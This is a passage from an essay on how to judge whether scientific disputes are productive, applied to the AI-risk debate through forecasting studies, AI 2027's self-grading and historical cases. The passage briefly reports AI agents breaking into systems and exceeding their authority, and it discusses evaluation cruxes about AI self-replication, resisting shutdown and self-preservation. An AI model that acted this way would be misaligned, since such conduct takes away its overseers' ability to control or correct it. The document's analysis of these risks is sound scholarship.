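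Neither METR nor any similar organisation appears to have reached that conclusion by late November 2026, so the crux, as worded, has not come true. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't satisfy it, because the agent may have gained some resources but didn't show that it could copy itself or keep running once people tried to shut it down. Evaluators would have to find all three abilities. A model that made excellent plans but could not carry them out would fail the test.

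Even if evaluators report the third ability, avoiding deactivation, people may argue about it because the wording is ambiguous. It might be enough for an AI system to rent computers from several providers, so that its other copies keep running when one provider closes an account. Or the system might have to break into well-protected computing centres, which is much harder.

If the crux does come true, an observer can apply the marker fairly precisely. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median sceptic gave the crux a 1 per cent chance and said that it would raise their credence in catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A sceptic who gave those answers and then moved only to 0.12 per cent would have made about 8 per cent of the predicted change, measured in log-odds. Blake, the sceptic in the earlier example, had promised to move only from 0.20 to 0.22, so the observer should expect almost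 no change from Blake.

Other questions in the study concerned more extreme events. The sceptics would have raised their estimate to 1.3 per cent after two AI disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing $10 billion of damage within three days. Nothing on that scale has happened. They would have raised it to 1.5 per cent if an AI system had decided by itself to influence a democratic election and succeeded.

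The median sceptic said that some results that might look surprising would not change their forecast. One was AI solving a problem from a list of famous open problems in mathematics. Another was four peer-reviewed demonstrations, in different fields, of AI models pursuing instrumental goals such as self-preservation. Those demonstrations would not have changed the median concerned participant's forecast either, and one concerned participant said they would not be very difficult to produce. If the sceptics read such papers today and keep their forecasts, they are responding as they said they would.

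The sceptics had said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would do more to change their minds than theory. The incidents of 2026 are such demonstrations, at least of agents exceeding their authority, but none of the study's questions quite matches them. Rosenberg and colleagues also foresaw that a person who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may assume that any alarming report is true only on a technicality. Someone would have to ask the 22 participants again to find out whether the incidents changed their forecasts.

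### Where the concerned camp was wrong

*AI 2027* has graded its own predictions. It assumed that the Chinese government would by now have brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a priority, and it accepts that this hasn't happened. It calls its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen shows no increase. It also expected the leading AI company to be secure against organised criminals and disloyal employees. It now doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves that rating, since neither is secure even against its own AI agents.

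That last error doesn't support the sceptics' case. If AI companies are less secure than the concerned camp expected, the danger may be greater, so a failed prediction by one camp isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Tetlock would recognise some of the authors' explanations. They wonder whether they picked the wrong survey, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year ago. They also say that their security forecast looks better if judged only on the theft of models. Both points may be true, but the authors didn't similarly question measures that had favoured them. They were stricter about revenue, noting that it depends on much besides what AI can do.

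Their most important error was overestimating how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that by the group's own scoring this measure stood at only 17 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that their estimate for the start of 2025 had been too high, but that the speed-up had since grown about as fast as they predicted. The critic accepted the explanation and corrected the article. But the claim about growth depends on the group's own estimates, because they can't observe the speed-up directly, and the same people made the forecast, the corrected starting point and the later estimate.

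Kokotajlo has also conceded that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in his 2021 scenario. This concession is more relevant to the dispute than another change of date because it concerns a prediction about harm. If people are harder to manipulate than he thought, one way AI might gain power is somewhat less likely.

Almost all of the group's other revisions are about speed. By August 2026 it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65 per cent earlier in the year. Such revisions do not affect the hard core of the concerned view, which is that superhuman AI with the wrong aims would defeat its safeguards. A person could move her median forecast from 2028 to 2035 and back without reconsidering how dangerous strong AGI would be.

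In the same discussion, Lifland said he expected plenty of evidence to distinguish the two views before strong AGI arrives, but little of it conclusive. "So I worry that in practice people won't update," he wrote. One way to reduce that risk is to write down how much each result would change one's views, as the 2023 participants did. Both sides could do this for whatever they expect to learn in 2027, including what they would conclude about the danger.

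## How the markers can mislead

No single one of the four markers is necessary or sufficient for a dispute to be productive.

| Marker | Productive without it | Present, but of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Rival predictions | Interpretations of quantum mechanics, which led to Bell's theorem | The Ehrlich–Simon bet |
| A narrowing gap | The present dispute over the Hubble constant, where the gap has grown relative to the errors | Measurements of the speed of light before 1941 |
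| Engagement | Research on the cytoplasm, which most Mendelians ignored | Late medieval disputations |
| Changes of mind | The earlier dispute over the Hubble constant, whose leaders held firm while others improved the methods | Research on ulcers after Palmer's study |

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more by 1990. They agreed on the metals, the dates and an adjustment for inflation. All five prices fell and Ehrlich paid, but neither man changed his view of population growth. The bet met every condition for a good test except one. Metal prices over a decade depend heavily on recessions and the starting year, so the result was weak evidence about either theory.

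*Controversy spaces* (Nudler, 2018) describes a medieval disputation as a sort of trial. A proponent defended a thesis against an opponent under elaborate rules, and a master summed up the arguments and gave a verdict. Neither side could avoid the other's objections. Bacon and Descartes, reacting against the abuse of the method, thought that people who wanted to understand nature should investigate it instead of arguing.

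Of the markers, changes of mind are the closest to conclusive. By definition, evidence and argument change nothing in a stalemate, so a dispute in which evidence really does change people's beliefs isn't one. Such a dispute may still be unproductive. Ulcer researchers changed their minds in response to Palmer's result, much as the marker requires, and their field was then wrong for nearly thirty years.

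### The tobacco industry's campaign

By the early 1950s several studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. In January 1954 American tobacco companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. They appointed a respected geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, to direct the research, and over the next four decades they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. But the line "Doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 memo written at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson.

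An observer in 1958 might well have thought the dispute was healthy, since there was even a testable rival hypothesis. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that a gene could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers. If one in ten non-smokers carried it, at least nine in ten smokers would have to. Nobody had found such a gene. Epidemiologists still use Cornfield's reasoning to judge whether a hidden cause could explain a correlation, so Fisher's dissent was productive for a time.

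The companies' dissent continued for decades after that. They seemed to pass the marker of rival predictions because they called for more research, but they did not say what result would persuade them. They also appeared to engage, since they discussed their critics' studies in detail, but they kept repeating objections that others had answered. They clearly failed the other two markers. The US Surgeon General's committee concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and most scientists came to agree, but Philip Morris did not publicly acknowledge the consensus until 1999.

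These failures became visible after about ten years. But they don't prove that dissent is manufactured, because a sincere holdout such as Priestley would fail the same two markers.

### Criteria for harmful dissent

Dissenters' motives can mislead as a sign of whether their dissent is productive. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) consider a case in which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They don't treat rewarding a particular result or serving a political agenda as enough to condemn the offer. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and the desire for money or fame can usefully lead them to pursue different lines of research. Motives are also hard to establish, and some people who reject climate science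 are sincere.

Biddle and Leuschner instead propose four conditions that are jointly sufficient for dissent from a hypothesis to hinder the growth of knowledge:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. It protects producers from the risk of a false alarm by exposing the public to more risk.
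4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, illustrates the second and third conditions. About 90 per cent of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Bisphenol A is dangerous because it resembles oestrogen, so those studies were unlikely to detect any harm.

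Bad research does not usually hold a field back. Physicists can ignore a poor argument against Einstein's account of simultaneity, because no powerful group would gain from promoting it. Climate scientists have found poor arguments harder to ignore. In 2005 the congressman Joe Barton cited criticisms of a temperature graph that Michael Mann and colleagues had published, and demanded details of Mann's funding, data and computer code. Mann had to find a lawyer and put other work aside.

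The criteria fit tobacco well, but in *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that they miss other harmful dissent. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, act against the interests of drug companies. Climate dissent helps oil producers but hurts producers of renewable energy. The problem with the second condition is that the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, because one sees a signal where the other sees noise.

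Miller points out in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that the examples do not strictly refute the conditions, which were only meant to be sufficient. But they do make the conditions less useful, because a policymaker relying on them would fail to recognise AIDS denial. The objection about signal and noise is more serious because Biddle and Leuschner's main example depends on telling the two apart. They say that Mann's critics discarded a real warming pattern as noise. Other researchers can check this by reanalysing the data, so the standard is meaningful, but a lay observer would need their help to apply it.

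Miller proposes three alternative conditions, any one of which makes dissent inappropriate: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, or it uses a standard of proof that makes some results almost unattainable. His example of the last is an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybirds. Almost all the ladybirds had died by the eighth day, so in the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

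The third condition is the easiest to apply, because one can compare the two experiments without judging anyone's politics. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) also gives less weight to motives and consequences, and treats skewed research and effective public dissemination as essential.

None of these proposals leads to a simple verdict on the AI dispute. Some of the people who warn most loudly work for companies that would lose money from strict regulation. Nobody has established conventional standards for estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, so it is hard to say who is violating them.

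Using the markers to decide who gets a hearing is also dangerous. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, argue that two popular tests of appropriate dissent both fail. One requires dissenters to respond to criticism, and the other requires them to share some standards with their opponents. Miller asks who would judge whether a dissenter had responded. In a heated dispute, the judges would often be the people the dissenter was criticising.

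### Staged engagement and small updates

If a camp knew that an observer was looking for the markers, it could imitate them more carefully than the tobacco companies did. The economist Charles Goodhart noted that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. If funders rewarded camps for changing their minds, a camp could lower its estimate from 20 per cent to 19 and raise it again the next year. It could also publish a fair summary of its opponents' case and concede a trivial error to look engaged, while changing nothing else.

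Small updates are easier to expose if people have said beforehand how far a result would move them. To test whether a camp is engaging with its opponents, observers can ask the opponents whether its summary of their views is fair, and check whether the camp has started any research it would not otherwise have done.

### The wait for gravitational waves

In 1916 Einstein predicted that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. Physicists then argued for decades about whether the waves were real or an artefact of the coordinates in the equations. In 1936 Einstein thought he and Nathan Rosen had proved that the waves didn't exist, but he later learned that the proof was faulty. The LIGO detectors in the United States finally recorded a wave in September 2015.

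In about 1965, halfway through this period, the theory was fairly well worked out. Richard Feynman had argued in 1957 that a passing gravitational wave would make beads slide along a sticky rod, and that the wave must carry energy because the friction would heat the rod. But after half a century nobody had detected a wave, and Joseph Weber, working in Maryland with large aluminium cylinders, was one of the few people trying. An observer would probably have concluded that the theorists were making progress but that the experimental question was stuck, perhaps permanently. The wave that LIGO eventually recorded changed the length of the detector's four-kilometre arms by a few thousandths of the width of a proton, far less than any instrument of 1965 could measure.

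The observer could have found one encouraging sign in physicists' broad agreement about what would count as a detection. When Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves, other groups built similar instruments, saw nothing and within a few years had mostly rejected his claim. If a dispute has produced no results, two useful questions are therefore whether the camps can describe the instrument they lack and whether anyone is trying to build it. The answers also help to distinguish a stagnating research programme from one whose supporters are making excuses.

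Some disputes are worth having even when no experiment could settle them. Billon and Vellozzo, in *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, call a dispute persistent only if the evidence has stayed much the same for long enough for everyone to share and assess the arguments. They accept that persistence is a reason to suspect that a dispute is pointless, perhaps because the parties are using a word differently or because both are wrong. Their counterexample is an eighteenth-century controversy over mathematical functions. Jean d'Alembert wanted a single formula to describe the starting shape of a vibrating string, while Leonhard Euler also allowed shapes with corners, such as that of a plucked string. The dispute seemed to be only about the meaning of a word, and no experiment could have settled it, but it helped lead mathematicians to the much more general concept of a function that they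 use today.

### When the parties lack shared standards

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin described what he called *deep disagreement*, in which the parties' underlying principles clash and they share too few beliefs, preferences and procedures to resolve the conflict. By contrast, two people who get different answers to a sum can settle the matter with a calculator they both trust. The parties to a deep disagreement may both be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and still neither will accept the other's reasons. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot settle such a dispute.

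Maiolo (2026), in *Más allá del consenso*, largely accepts this but argues that a deep disagreement can still force each side to improve its theory. His example is the rivalry between two accounts of the chemical bond, both from the late 1920s. In valence-bond theory, electrons stay in the orbitals of individual atoms, and a bond forms where these orbitals overlap. In molecular-orbital theory, electrons occupy orbitals that extend over the whole molecule.

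Valence-bond theory was dominant until the late 1940s. Supporters of molecular orbitals then explained more of what chemists observed, including why magnets attract oxygen, and by the 1960s most chemists had adopted their theory. Anyone judging the dispute at that point would have thought it was nearly over. In the 1970s, however, supporters of valence bonds began to answer the criticisms. Some were unfounded, since Linus Pauling had already given an account of oxygen that critics had overlooked. Others were justified, and chemists met them by adding structures that early versions of the theory had left out. Arieh Warshel later used a form of the theory to study how enzymes work, and both theories are still in use.

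Maiolo argues that neither theory would have improved as much without pressure from the other. This is plausible, but the chemists' disagreement doesn't seem very deep in Fogelin's sense. Both sides accepted quantum mechanics and compared their calculations with the same spectra and molecular shapes. If chemists carry both methods far enough, they even get the same answer. The case shows that camps with incompatible pictures can help each other when they share tests, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so without shared tests.

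### Is the dispute over AI a deep disagreement?

Some findings from the 2023 collaboration suggest that it is. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two groups began from different views of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread and large mammals died out on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for prediction.

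The disagreement about theoretical arguments could produce most of the gap by itself. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 50 per cent if a certain argument is sound and 0.1 per cent if it isn't. One thinks arguments of this kind are sound half the time, so her credence is about 25 per cent. The other thinks they are sound one time in a hundred, so his is about 0.6 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative, as the participants did not express their views this way.) Going over the argument again won't help much, because he distrusts all arguments of this kind.

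They could instead look at whether such arguments have turned out to be right in the past. In 1933, years before anyone had discovered fission, Leo Szilard correctly reasoned that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. But Ehrlich was wrong when he argued in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. More cases would be informative, but the two sides would first have to agree on which past arguments resemble the one about AI.

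Differences in values seem to matter less. One sceptic in the study saw no reason for policy to treat a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity differently from a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high".

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reach a similar conclusion from a very different source. In the September 2026 revision, they used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast have said about AI since 2018. The models broke each argument into premises, including some the speaker left unstated. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved all the others.

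| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

(The rest concerned definitions.)

One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as filters block spam, and he points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy says controlling superintelligence permanently would be like keeping a vastly complex program free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

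Podcast guests may not mention their values, and the models may not have inferred them correctly. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check how the models classified disagreements. Still, the method can detect conflicts over values. In arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of disagreements. Some guests accepted that a chatbot reduces loneliness but denied that it offers the kind of relationship people should want.

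More importantly, none of the categories covers standards of evidence. If LeCun and Yampolskiy differ over how far to trust a long theoretical argument, the models would have to record this as a disagreement about causes or forecasts, or miss it. Koçak and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the dispute is not mainly moral, but it could still be deep in Fogelin's sense.

I think the AI dispute is only partly a deep disagreement. The two groups in 2023 differed over how much theory is worth, but they shared enough standards to agree that findings by METR would matter, and for the sceptics to say which demonstrations would change their minds.

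### What a fair test of the markers would require

We know the outcomes of the historical cases that make the markers look convincing, so it is easy to look back at one, such as continental drift, and pick out the signs that mattered. Historians also write less about disputes in which people made bold predictions, ran the tests and learned nothing of interest. We therefore can't use the historical cases to judge how reliable the markers are.

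To test the markers, researchers could choose 200 current disputes from several fields, using a rule that doesn't depend on how promising they look. Trained raters would score each dispute on the four markers and seal the scores. Ten years later, judges who had not seen the scores would decide which disputes had produced something valuable for their fields. Suppose they judged 100 disputes productive, and 60 of those had shown rival predictions, compared with 30 of the other 100. That marker would have a likelihood ratio of 2. An observer who began with even odds that a dispute was productive could then raise her credence to 67 per cent after seeing rival predictions.

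The judges would still have to guess what a field would have lacked without its dispute. Well-funded fields may have both more tests and more discoveries, so the researchers would need to compare disputes in fields with similar budgets. The markers also overlap with the definition of productiveness, since a dispute with rival predictions is likely to bring new tests. To avoid counting the same thing twice, the judges could count only results that people outside the dispute later used.

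A quicker version would give raters the literature on obscure past disputes up to a certain date, with the names removed. Language models would be poor raters, because they may have learned from their training data how the disputes ended.

The 2023 collaboration provides a small prospective test of one marker, since anyone can later check whether the 22 participants changed their minds as they said they would. But this won't show whether disputes among such people lead to more discoveries.

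### Reading the markers together

The markers depend on one another, so simply counting them can mislead. An observer should first check whether the camps make different predictions. If they don't, no result can surprise one camp more than the other, and the fact that neither has changed its view means very little.

A gap between the camps that hasn't narrowed can be much stronger evidence of a stalemate after a decisive result than before one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that before any decisive result the gap fails to narrow in 80 per cent of productive disputes and 90 per cent of stalemates. A gap that hasn't narrowed then favours a stalemate by only 9 to 8. Now suppose that after a result the camps had clearly disagreed about beforehand, the gap fails to narrow in 20 per cent of productive disputes but still in 90 per cent of stalemates. A gap that hasn't narrowed now favours a stalemate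 by 4.5 to 1.

| What the observer finds | How to read it |
|---|---|
| No rival predictions, no narrowing, no changes of mind | Little evidence either way, as nothing has tested the camps |
| Rival predictions and a clear result, but no narrowing and no changes of mind | Strong evidence of a stalemate, unless the losing camp proposes a new test |
| Narrowing without new evidence | Probably conformity or deference |
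| Changes of mind, but a widening gap | Possibly productive; look for another question that affects how each side reads the evidence |
| New results on both sides, but little engagement | Productive so far, though each side may waste the other's work |
| Accurate summaries and polite replies, but no change in claims, tests or credences | Possibly staged; ask the opponents, and see what happens after the next result |

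When the markers conflict, the ones that are hardest to fake should count for more. A prediction with a date and a probability is better evidence than a friendly debate, and people changing their minds as much as they said they would is better evidence than a list of errors they admit. It also matters whose behaviour is being judged. During the tobacco dispute, scientists as a whole responded to the evidence while the companies did not, and a legislator who averaged the two would have thought the question much more open than it was.

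Any such reading can go out of date. Nudler describes how the controversy over genetically modified organisms began among molecular biologists, who agreed on safety rules in 1975. Ecologists then objected that laboratory studies ignored the risks to the environment, and once farmers were planting modified crops on a large scale, companies, campaigners and politicians joined in. The outcome came to depend less on evidence and more on interests and power. Koçak and colleagues warn that the AI dispute could go the same way, with disagreements about causes and forecasts turning into conflicts of identity and values. If that happened, earlier favourable readings would no longer be reliable.
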